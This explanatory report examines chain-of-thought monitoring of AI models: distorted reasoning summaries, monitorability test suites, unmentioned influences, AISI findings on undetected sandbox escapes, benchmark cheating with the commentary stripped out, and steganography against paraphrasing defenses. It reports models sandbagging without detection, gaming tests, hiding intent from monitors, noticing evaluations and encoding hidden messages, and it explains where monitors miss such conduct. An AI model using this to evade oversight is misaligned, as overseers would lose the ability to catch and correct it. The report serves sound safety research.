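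Panfilov and colleagues suggest that such errors arise because a weaker model summarizes the work of a stronger one. If so, the problem could persist as models improve, unless providers improve the summarizers at the same pace.

However, the evidence is limited. The researchers describe three distorted summaries and give no overall error rate. One altered case in nine is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 50%. All the cases are mathematics problems, whereas an agent also reasons about tools, files and instructions.

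The reconstructions may also differ from the originals. A matching length makes large omissions unlikely but can't confirm every word, and two of the three examples depend on very little text, one on a single phrase and the other on a question mark. The letter-pair example is more reliable, because a reconstruction error is very unlikely to have produced a whole calculation that led to a sensible answer. Others will find it hard to repeat the comparison because the providers have since fixed the flaw that made it possible.

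### How the same edits could mislead an overseer

None of these edits changed the answer to a mathematics problem, and anyone can check such an answer. The edits would matter more when the overseer relies on the reasoning to judge how much to trust the result.

Suppose a company asks an agent why a server crashed. The agent writes in its reasoning that the cause is probably the same memory leak as last month. It searches the logs for signs of a leak and finds some. It tries and fails twice to reproduce the crash. Then it reports that a memory leak caused the crash. A summary a fifth as long as the reasoning might read, "I examined the logs and traced the crash to a memory leak."

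An engineer who read the full reasoning would see that the agent had settled on a cause before looking at the evidence, that it was unsure, and that its only direct test had failed. Any of these would be a reason to look for other causes. An engineer who read only the summary would see an investigation that led straight to its conclusion. The summary would then seem to support the agent's report independently, although both omit the same facts.

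The comparison by Panfilov and colleagues only partly supports this example, since the Opus summaries mostly did reveal that the answer came first. The lost hedge fits Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that models often dropped the limits on a claim when summarizing scientific papers. The area example shows a summarizer mislabeling a failed attempt, but nobody has measured how often summarizers leave failed attempts out.

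Omitting a single sentence can also change whether an answer is judged honest. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), OpenAI classifies a false answer as an "intentional hallucination" if the model's reasoning indicates that it knew the answer was false. If a summary leaves out the sentence in which the model admits this, the same answer looks like an honest mistake.

### Outside studies that rely on summaries

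The same paper collects published cases in which a model's reasoning supports one outcome and the model then produces another. One of its sources used summaries from a public API, so a mismatch there may have arisen in the summary. The reasoning could have switched to the other outcome in a passage that the summarizer left out. Other cases come from developers who can read their own models' reasoning, such as OpenAI, which tested whether a monitor could predict features of GPT-5.6's final responses from its reasoning. Some of OpenAI's estimates rest on only two to five responses, so full access doesn't guarantee strong evidence.

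*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested models on long logic puzzles made of rules and facts, asking whether a certain statement followed. In half the puzzles it did not, because the researchers had altered one necessary fact. A model that answered "unprovable" may have noticed that a necessary fact was missing, or it may have given up. The researchers read the reasoning to tell which, but for GPT-5.5 they had only summaries, so their judgment of that model depended on what the summaries included.

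On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times. The researchers had GPT-5.5 itself analyze the summaries, with these results:

| What the summary gave as the reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The fact that was really missing | 34 |
| A different fact, which was in fact provable | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete proof | 15 |
| No reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is not faithful to how the answer really follows, since only 40% of the summaries cite the right fact. But a poor summary of good reasoning would look like the 29 cases in the last two rows, as in the example of the letter pairs. If those cases are excluded as missing data, the share rises to 34 of 55, or 62%. The 21 summaries that cite a wrong fact are stronger evidence against the model. Even in those cases, the summarizer might have presented a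 suspicion as the model's conclusion when the model later dropped it.

The researchers acknowledge that having only summaries limits their analysis. They also studied DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning they could read, and only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers came with the right missing fact. Models can therefore reach correct answers for wrong reasons even when no summarizer has altered their reasoning. This result does not show how often GPT-5.5 did so, and its 40% is not directly comparable with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 11%, because the first figure comes from summaries and the second from full reasoning.

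Scores based on summaries can also change when the model does not. Summaries for Anthropic's older models begin with a few lines of more detailed reasoning, while those for Claude Mythos Preview are condensed from the first token. OpenAI uses different summarizers for different models and offers some of them at more than one level of detail. Before concluding that a new model expresses doubt less often, a researcher would have to rule out a change of summarizer. Researchers could estimate the effect by summarizing a model's public reasoning with another model and scoring both versions.

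### Asking the model to reason in its answer

Researchers who can't read the hidden reasoning might ask the model to work through the problem in its visible answer, which no summarizer alters. But the model may reason differently in text meant for a reader.

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared hidden and visible reasoning in six models. The two kinds of reasoning differed consistently in a few features, including the amount of self-talk, checking and backtracking from failed ideas. For some models, one or two features were enough to tell them apart with over 90% accuracy. The gap grew on harder problems and when reasoning changed the model's final answer, which are the cases where an overseer has most to learn from visible reasoning.

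The study also tested monitoring directly. In one experiment, the models sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a test, knowing that a monitor would read their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 sandbagged undetected in 47% of cases when it reasoned in its answer, compared with 8% when it reasoned in its hidden thinking. This was because the models selectively left explicit statements of intent out of the visible text. In another experiment, the prompt contained a hint at the answer, and monitors found it much harder to detect when models used the hint from their visible reasoning than from their hidden thinking.

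The study concludes that visible reasoning can't simply stand in for hidden reasoning in research on covert behavior or sabotage. Anthropic normally returns only summaries of Sonnet 4's thinking, so unless the researchers had special access, the 8% figure for that model describes monitors that read summaries. That would be encouraging, because the summaries would have exposed far more sandbagging than the model's visible reasoning did, despite the information they lose. Even the full hidden reasoning may leave out what drove a model's behavior, so a low rate of covert success does not mean that the text is complete.

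Anthropic may refuse requests that ask several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. Its guide directs developers instead to the "thinking" field, which contains a summary of that reasoning.

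## Monitors that read the full written reasoning

Monitors inside AI companies can read the full reasoning that customers see only in summary. This text includes every word the model wrote before it acted or answered, but it only partly explains how the model arrived at that action or answer.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each with a forward pass, a large calculation over all the text so far. The chain of thought records only the chosen tokens. If a question is easy enough, the model can work out the answer within a forward pass and write nothing about how it did so. It may even have an answer before it writes any reasoning, in which case the reasoning justifies a choice it has already made.

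Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes the computation behind the answer. They don't understand the inner workings of models nearly well enough to check this directly. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025; ICML 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore study what a monitor can predict about a model's behavior from what it reads, rather than faithfulness. The agent that repaired the date parser wrote that skipping a test would be quicker. That sentence is enough for a monitor to predict the agent's behavior, even if it leaves out most of what went into the decision.

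OpenAI gives two reasons to expect a model to write down its plans to cheat. Training rewards only the final answer, so a model gains nothing by keeping its plans out of its reasoning. Training also favors reasoning that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, including plans to cheat when cheating earns the reward. The argument fails if developers penalize bad-looking reasoning, because a model can then learn to misbehave without writing about it.

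### Three ways to test a monitor

To score a monitor, a tester must know the right verdict without relying on the reasoning. OpenAI's suite of 13 evaluations establishes that verdict in three ways.

In an intervention test, the tester changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the model's behavior changes. For example, the tester might add a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is D. If the model then picks D much more often, the hint must have caused some of those answers, and the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning.

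Process tests use problems that have only a few known solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few specific theorems. Human experts list the solutions. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.

Outcome-property tests check whether a monitor notices something that the output itself reveals. In one, the model gets a programming task with test cases that no honest program should be able to pass. If its program passes them anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice. Tests of this kind are the closest to an overseer's actual job.

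The score, called g-mean², is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, which is the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Ordinary accuracy would mislead here. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that catches 85% of cheating runs and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765.

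Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose the model picks D in 20% of attempts without the hint and in 80% with it. At least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of the D answers given with the hint must be due to it. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in 75% or more of those answers is given a sensitivity of 1. If it reports the influence in 45%, its sensitivity is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. This method may overestimate sensitivity, since the true share of answers caused by the hint may be higher than 75%.

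### Longer reasoning, training and model size

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that scores across the whole suite are roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A monitor with such a score would miss between a fifth and a third of cases even if it never raised a false alarm. Scores also vary widely between tests. OpenAI found very low monitorability on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

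Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. When OpenAI used o4-mini, one of its smaller models, as the monitor and let it think for longer, its scores also rose faster if it could see the chain of thought of the model it was monitoring.

Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Developers can get similar ability from a large model that reasons little or a smaller model that reasons more. The smaller model uses more computing power for the same work, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". To study this tax, the researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of 100. They trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

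A developer can also ask the model about its behavior afterwards, for example by asking "Did you do something sketchy?" The model still has its earlier reasoning in context, and it reasons again before it replies. Monitors improved when they read this second round of reasoning, and improved further when the researchers repeated the question. They improved less when they read only the replies. So the models admitted more in their reasoning than in their replies, which is a reason not to substitute an agent's answers for its chain of thought.

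Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, did not seem to harm monitorability much. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI warned at the time that two runs were little evidence and that much larger ones might have a different effect. It has since become less optimistic, as described below.

### Objections to the tests

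Only the outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor can spot a harmful act. A model that readily names the hint it used or the theorem it applied may be good at explaining its work but no more likely to reveal sabotage. OpenAI says it is an open question how well tests of harmless behavior predict real failures.

Those other tests have become more important because the outcome-property tests can't score a monitor when the model never misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the suite to compare two Google models. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one outcome-property test that OpenAI had made public, so that test produced no score for it.

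Models' scores on the same intervention test are also less directly comparable than they look, because they can be based on different questions. The test can use a question only if the hint changes the model's answer often enough, and a hint that sways one model may not sway another. When outside researchers reran the hint tests on three open models, an average of only 3% to 24% of questions qualified, depending on the model and the set of questions.

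The same researchers found that some of the "impossible" programming tasks are possible. The tests limit a program's length to a small fraction of the length of a reference solution, whose writer may have cared more about clarity than brevity. In one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the problem honestly in 93. Because passing the test counts as cheating, the monitor was scored as wrong for finding nothing suspicious. In other cases the limit was so implausible that the model took it for a typo, explained why, and changed it, which is debatable as cheating. When the researchers counted only clear-cut cheating on the length-limited tasks, the geometric mean of the monitor's two rates rose by about 17 percentage points, so some of the cheating that seemed to be missing from the reasoning had been mislabeled.

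These faults make the scores imprecise, and some make monitors look worse than they are. The situations researchers choose to test raise a more serious doubt.

### Influences the model does not mention

Many tests of monitoring give the model something to hide, by assigning it a secret task or warning it that it will not be deployed if it seems too capable. Duzan and Cooper Stickland asked whether monitors do as well when something influences the model but nobody has told it to hide that influence.

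The researchers gave seven reasoning models two versions of each task. In one task, the model chooses between two flights. The implicit version mentions in passing that one airline has faced criticism over its labor practices. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on that detail and to hide that it did. The detail always counts against the option the model had chosen without it, and the researchers screened for stable first choices, so a switch is good evidence that the detail influenced the model.

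The other tasks work similarly. Models rated essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing from descriptions that included irrelevant details, such as a poet being vegan. They answered very hard multiple-choice questions after seeing worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. They also chose a programming library after the user mentioned something like a colleague's preference.

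The monitor, based on GPT-5, read the reasoning and was given the exact influence to look for, information an ordinary overseer would not have. The table shows the share of influenced decisions in which the monitor found the influence.

| Task | Told to act on the detail and hide it | Detail present without comment | The same, with a guidance prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two everyday options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
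| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of programming library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The models were bad at keeping a secret on request because they tended to discuss the request in their reasoning. When there was no request to discuss, a remark about an airline could change their choice while their reasoning covered only price and departure times. The programming task was the exception, as the models usually mentioned the detail that had swayed them.

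The last column should worry companies that deploy these models. A guidance prompt is an instruction a developer might add to make decisions fairer, such as telling the model to focus on price, timing and convenience rather than background details. In the two-option task, the prompt barely reduced how often models switched, but it removed most of the remaining evidence from their written reasoning. An overseer who compared the reasoning with and without the prompt would probably conclude that the instruction had worked.

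For the three Claude models, the monitor had only Anthropic's summaries, so a summarizer could have removed some of the mentions. That can't explain the whole result, because the researchers had the full reasoning of the other four models, and with the guidance prompt all seven models fell to between 2% and 7% in the two-option task.

Detection improved when the influence took work to understand. In a further version, the prompt replaced the statement that the airline's parent company had broken wage laws with a chain of facts about licences, contractors and fines, which the model had to connect. On the remarks that the researchers could rewrite in this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. Most models needed written reasoning to follow a chain of six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't need it until the chain had 15. If that trend continues, stronger models will be able to take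 in more complicated influences without writing about them.

### Silence in reasoning the model needs

A common explanation for such silence is that the model did not need written reasoning to decide, and wrote it afterwards as a justification. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring becomes reliable once a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this claim in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026).

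The researchers' main example is diagnosing thyroid disease. A model reads 22 facts about a patient, including age, sex, medication and laboratory results, and chooses among ten conditions. The researchers first made the model answer without reasoning. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it.

Next they removed one fact from the prompt and compared how often the model was right with and without it, sampling its reasoning up to 2,000 times for each version. The arithmetic is the same as for the hint. If the model is right 80% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 60% without, at least a quarter of its correct answers with that fact present depended on it. Another model then judged whether the reasoning used the fact. Merely restating the patient's sex at the start did not count.

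For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a field labeled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. A second medical dataset produced similar failures for sex and age.

The original explanation could still hold if the model needed its reasoning to interpret the laboratory values and then added the patient's sex only at the end, in a single forward pass. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and found the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. They inserted the fact into the prompt, kept the reasoning up to that point, and had the model answer immediately. If the model used the fact only at the end, this should have reproduced most of the fact's effect. It reproduced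 about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine field. The facts must therefore have influenced the reasoning as the model wrote it, although they did not appear in it as reasons.

A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so these are failures of explanation, not misconduct. The largest model tested has 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The method can't show that a fact had no influence, so a model that listed every fact as important would get a perfect score.

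Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behavior itself requires many consecutive steps of thought. If they are right, an agent that has to plan an elaborate data theft will probably write the plan down. But an agent that slightly favors one supplier, or reviews code written by a copy of itself a little more leniently, may write nothing that reveals the bias to a monitor.

### The UK institute's two reports

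The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, published *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026. The report, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-profit groups. It described how the conditions that oversight depends on were likely to weaken unless somebody intervened. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor described oversight at the time as "Not great, not terrible". Overseers could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad, for example through the models' reasoning or because they admitted it, but several things that made this easy might not last.

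By December the institute had results from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix) reported the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

One measure of how much thinking a model can do without writing it down is how hard a mathematics problem it can solve with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably do a fair amount of other thinking without writing it down, though mathematics problems are only a stand-in for that.

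AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, but AISI has no figures on how often they do it unprompted. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented models' lack of this ability as a safeguard.

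In a third experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. An overseer would have to rely on actions in the same way if the reasoning became uninformative. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only as DERWENT.

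The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure estimates the risk from the public product. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that simple misconduct is harder to see in a list of actions.

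The models' awareness of being watched complicates all such tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI found agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is reading it. If so, telling agents about a monitor could make them harder to monitor.

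Developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes how researchers outside OpenAI had already complained in September that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines models' abilities to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their reasoning contains, both of which should make monitoring harder. Models that predict text better after their initial training are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve models' control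 over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

This qualifies the company's finding from a year earlier that reinforcement learning did little harm. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, since the earlier study measured how well monitors did and the later one measures abilities that could undermine them. But the later result makes the earlier one much less reassuring. The link between these abilities and text prediction is particularly awkward, because better prediction is one of developers' main goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) therefore asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

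### What OpenAI's internal alerts can show

Companies already use such monitors on real work. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on a monitor of the coding agents that its employees use. The monitor had read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, with none at the highest level. It had also caught every case that employees had reported.

The last of these facts covers only the cases that employees noticed, so it doesn't establish a true-positive rate of 100%. Even if those cases were typical, the strength of the evidence would depend on how many there were. A monitor that catches only 74% of cases has a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten, and one that catches 94% has about the same chance of catching 50 out of 50.

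The incidents that employees notice are unlikely to be typical. They include an agent deleting the wrong folder or arguing with an instruction, which a monitor can also spot easily. The invented figures below show how much this can distort the result.

| | Cases | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Inconspicuous | 150 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 65 |

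The monitor has caught all 20 reported cases but missed 135 of the 200 cases overall. Nobody at the company could learn this from the reports and alerts, because none of the 135 appear in either. The experiments on unmentioned influences give a reason to take the second row seriously, because they show that a decision can go wrong while the reasoning reads like ordinary, sensible work.

For the same reason, the absence of top-level alerts could mean either that nothing that serious happened or that the monitor rated a serious case too low. If the monitor rated the case as moderate, a person could still find it among the 1,000 alerts, but if it rated the case as harmless, the case would be among the tens of millions of runs that nobody opens.

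The monitor may read every word, but the people who supervise it see only its alerts. If there were 20 million runs, the monitor raised an alert in about one of every 20,000. To its staff, a run that fell just short of the alert threshold looks the same as one with nothing suspicious in it. They would also see nothing from 500 runs in which agents worked around the same minor restriction, if each was too trivial for an alert, even though the monitor had the evidence each time.

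Adjusting a monitor based on its alerts can also make it worse over time, because staff see its false alarms but not its misses. A change that halves the false alarms but doubles the misses will look to them like an improvement.

As with Anthropic's reports on users, a random sample of the unflagged runs could reveal what the monitor missed, but serious cases are so rare that the sample would have to be huge. Suppose the monitor missed 1,000 cases in 20 million runs, as many as it flagged. Someone who read 1,000 unflagged runs would have a 5% chance of finding at least one missed case, and would have to read about 60,000 for a 95% chance. In practice, another AI model would have to do most of that reading, and it might well overlook the same things.

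An easier method is to plant runs that are known to be bad and count how many the monitor flags. UK AISI did something similar in its work on models that cheat in tests. It checked its monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, but it still treats the monitor's totals as a lower bound. If a company produces planted runs by instructing an agent to misbehave, a monitor may do better on them than on misconduct that nobody asked for, because instructions tend to show up in the reasoning, as Duzan and Cooper Stickland found.

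## The same runs with the reasoning rewritten or removed

Researchers can test how much a monitor depends on an agent's remarks about its own cheating by deleting those remarks and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on command-line tasks.

The tasks come from five public benchmarks and cover system administration, software engineering, machine learning and security. Each task has an automated test for whether the agent has succeeded. The researchers told agents to pass the test without solving the task as intended, in over 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks. After a second, more thorough round, they confirmed that 331 tasks could be cheated. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 produced the 3,632 cheating runs, along with 2,352 legitimate runs on the ordinary version of the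 tasks.

An AI judge separated cheating from honest solutions. People checked the first 49 environments with confirmed cheating and found no false positives, according to a follow-up by the same team, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026). The follow-up lowers the number of environments to 323 but keeps all 3,632 runs.

Each cheating run exists in three versions. The original has the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tool results. In the "sanitized" version, the commentary no longer mentions cheating openly, but the technical actions are the same. The "stripped" version has no commentary. Bercovich and colleagues call the deleted text "chain of thought", but it probably consists of remarks the agents made between tool calls, perhaps with some reasoning summaries, because the developers of all three models withhold the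 raw reasoning.

GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor and gave every run a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Version of the cheating runs | AUC | True-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate | Average score, cheating runs | Average score, legitimate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.968 | 82.4% | 0.959 | 0.178 |
| Sanitized | 0.947 | 61.9% | 0.908 | 0.178 |
| Stripped | 0.917 | 44.0% | 0.823 | 0.178 |

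Every row uses the same runs, so easier tasks or clumsier cheating can't explain the differences between rows. The differences are in the same direction as OpenAI's finding that monitors do better when they see the reasoning than when they see actions alone.

### Why AUC barely moves

Going by AUC, the monitor loses little when the commentary disappears. Going by the true-positive rate, it loses almost half of its catches. Both figures are correct, but AUC is the average true-positive rate over every possible false-positive rate f, from 0 to 1:

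AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

AUC averages a monitor's true-positive rate over all false-positive rates. Overseers can usually tolerate only false-positive rates below 5%, which make up one twentieth of that average. A monitor that caught nothing in this range could still have an AUC of 0.95. Above 5%, the published figures imply an average true-positive rate of at least 94% for the stripped runs and at least 97% for the originals. These rates are similar, but a monitor in that range flags, on average, about half of all harmless runs.

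Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, 100 of them bad, and sets its monitor to flag 5% of the harmless ones. Staff receive 495 false alarms whichever version the monitor reads. The monitor catches 82 of the bad runs with the original commentary, 62 with the sanitized commentary and 44 with none. Removing the commentary triples the number of missed runs, from 18 to 56, but the workload hardly changes because total alarms fall only from 577 to 539. The share of alarms that are genuine drops from about one in seven to one in twelve.

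The missed runs still looked suspicious. Stripped runs averaged 0.82 overall, so the 56% that fell below the alarm threshold must have averaged at least 0.68. But about one in 20 legitimate runs scored even higher. A company that could tolerate more false alarms would therefore catch many of the missed runs by lowering the threshold.

The legitimate runs have the same average score in every row, so the researchers evidently scored them only once, with their commentary in place. This keeps the threshold fixed, so the rows can be compared directly. But the 44% is not an estimate for a system that removes commentary from every run, as Claude Code's auto mode does with the agent's explanations. Without explanations, legitimate runs might look more suspicious, which would raise the threshold, or they might lose remarks that had sounded worse than they were, which would lower it.

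A stricter comparison would use the 1,216 runs in which agents solved the task honestly despite the instruction to cheat. The instruction may change how an agent works even when the agent doesn't cheat, and a monitor might react to that change instead of to the cheating.

### Cheating that resembles ordinary work

Sanitizing reduced AUC most for two kinds of cheating. AUC fell by 0.04 for "algorithmic simplification", in which the agent uses a trivially simple method that happens to pass, and by 0.03 for "constraint loopholes", in which the agent satisfies the wording of the task but not its purpose. For all cheating runs together, it fell by 0.02.

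An example from Zhong and colleagues suggests why. The task asked the agent to capture an application's network traffic and report which suspicious addresses it contacted. The agent instead copied the addresses from the application's source code into its report, which was all the test checked. The actions alone look like an engineer reading a file and writing down what it says, and an honest agent might do the same because it seems quicker. If the agent remarks that the test can't detect whether it captured any traffic, there is little doubt that it is cheating. Without such a remark, the monitor has to notice that the agent skipped the traffic capture the task required.

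A simple method can likewise be a trick or an honest first attempt, depending on what the agent knew about the method's weaknesses. Other cheating is visible from the tool call alone, such as when an agent replaces a system program with a script that prints the expected output.

Sometimes an action is clear but its outcome is ambiguous. One task required the agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times. No check run inside the test environment can distinguish the result from ordinary deletion, but the tool call shows which command the agent used.

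The loss also varied with the model that did the cheating:

| Agent | AUC, original | AUC, sanitized | AUC, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.969 | 0.955 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.954 |

Bercovich and colleagues suggest that some models cheat in ways that are easier to recognize from their actions. That may be right, but the monitor was itself GPT-5.4 and could have been better at recognizing its own behavior. Gemini also produced 41% of the cheating runs, so a different mix of agents would have changed the overall result.

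### Edited runs and agents that keep quiet

A run with its commentary deleted is a poor substitute for a run by an agent that never stated its intent. The agents in Terminal Wrench had been free to cheat openly, and only 38 runs are categorized as presenting an exploit as legitimate behavior. Deleting the commentary leaves the blatant actions in place, but an agent that avoided mentioning its intent might avoid those too, and a monitor could then catch fewer than 44% of its runs. But some exploits may be too complicated for an agent to work out without writing about them, in which case a quiet agent would cheat less often or more crudely.

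Sanitizing also creates clues. Once an editor removes the motive, the remaining commentary may not explain the agent's actions, and a careful monitor could notice the mismatch. An agent that gave an innocent account from the start could choose actions to fit it.

The instruction to cheat probably also inflates the monitor's initial score of 82%, since Duzan and Cooper Stickland found that models tend to discuss such instructions. On unprompted cheating, the monitor might start well below 82%, and its score would then have less room to fall when the reasoning is rewritten or removed.

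Other monitors might not lose anything without the reasoning. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested three small or inexpensive models on examples of cheating and honest work from other datasets. They removed the reasoning from both kinds of example, which avoids the uneven comparison in Terminal Wrench.

| Monitor | AUC, everything | AUC, reasoning removed | AUC, reasoning only |
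|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |

Without the reasoning, the weakest monitor improved and the strongest got worse. The weakest may have improved because the agent's explanations had swayed it or the longer text had confused it. Qwen3.5-4B was tested on 4,988 examples and the other two on a set of 800, so scores are directly comparable only within a row. All three did badly with the reasoning alone, which may partly be because some examples contain little or no reasoning.

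Quan and colleagues also had a model quote the most suspicious passages and a monitor judge only those quotations. As the monitor, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 when it picked its own passages but 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano, a weaker model, picked them.

### Paraphrasing as a safeguard

In the sanitized runs, the reasoning still read fluently but had lost meaning. Some researchers propose the opposite kind of rewriting as a safeguard, in which a second model rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning.

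The worry behind this is steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking text. Because a model reads its own earlier text as it writes, it could use an arbitrary choice, such as a bulleted list instead of a numbered one, to pass information to a later step. A monitor would see only a list. If a paraphraser turns every list into bullets, or picks a style at random, it keeps the items, which are part of the meaning, but the later step can't recover the original choice of style.

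Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model relied on the exact wording of its reasoning. They had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model continue from the new version and answer. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer. If the wording had carried useful information, accuracy should have dropped, but it hardly changed on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

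That was reassuring about one model, but a few months later *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that a model could learn such a code. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to agree with a user's politics, which it had to infer from an indirect biography. It learned to begin with one of 18 bland introductions, each of which stood for a different intermediate result. Its answers matched the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. A reader would have seen no sign of the inference. Even this explicit training failed in two of six attempts.

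To measure how well paraphrasing removes such codes, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid a random message in an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer, and another program tried to recover the message. For long messages, if n bits arrive intact in a fraction f of attempts, roughly f × n bits of information get through. For example, a 30-bit message that survives one time in 20 counts as a little under 1.5 bits. With paraphrasing, almost every scheme transmitted less than two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text.

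Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. But an agent could still hide a short message in a long run. At three bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of its writing could carry 300 bits, or about 40 characters of plain text. Short messages may also be the more realistic concern, since *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models learn to hide a given message more easily than to carry out hidden reasoning.

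### What paraphrasing costs

Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 would add 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time, at October 2023 prices and speeds. Quality hardly fell on mathematics problems, but it fell by 8% on open-ended requests, where wording matters more.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning. The researchers then trained one copy of the underlying model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies were almost equally accurate on new problems, so the original wording probably carried little hidden information.

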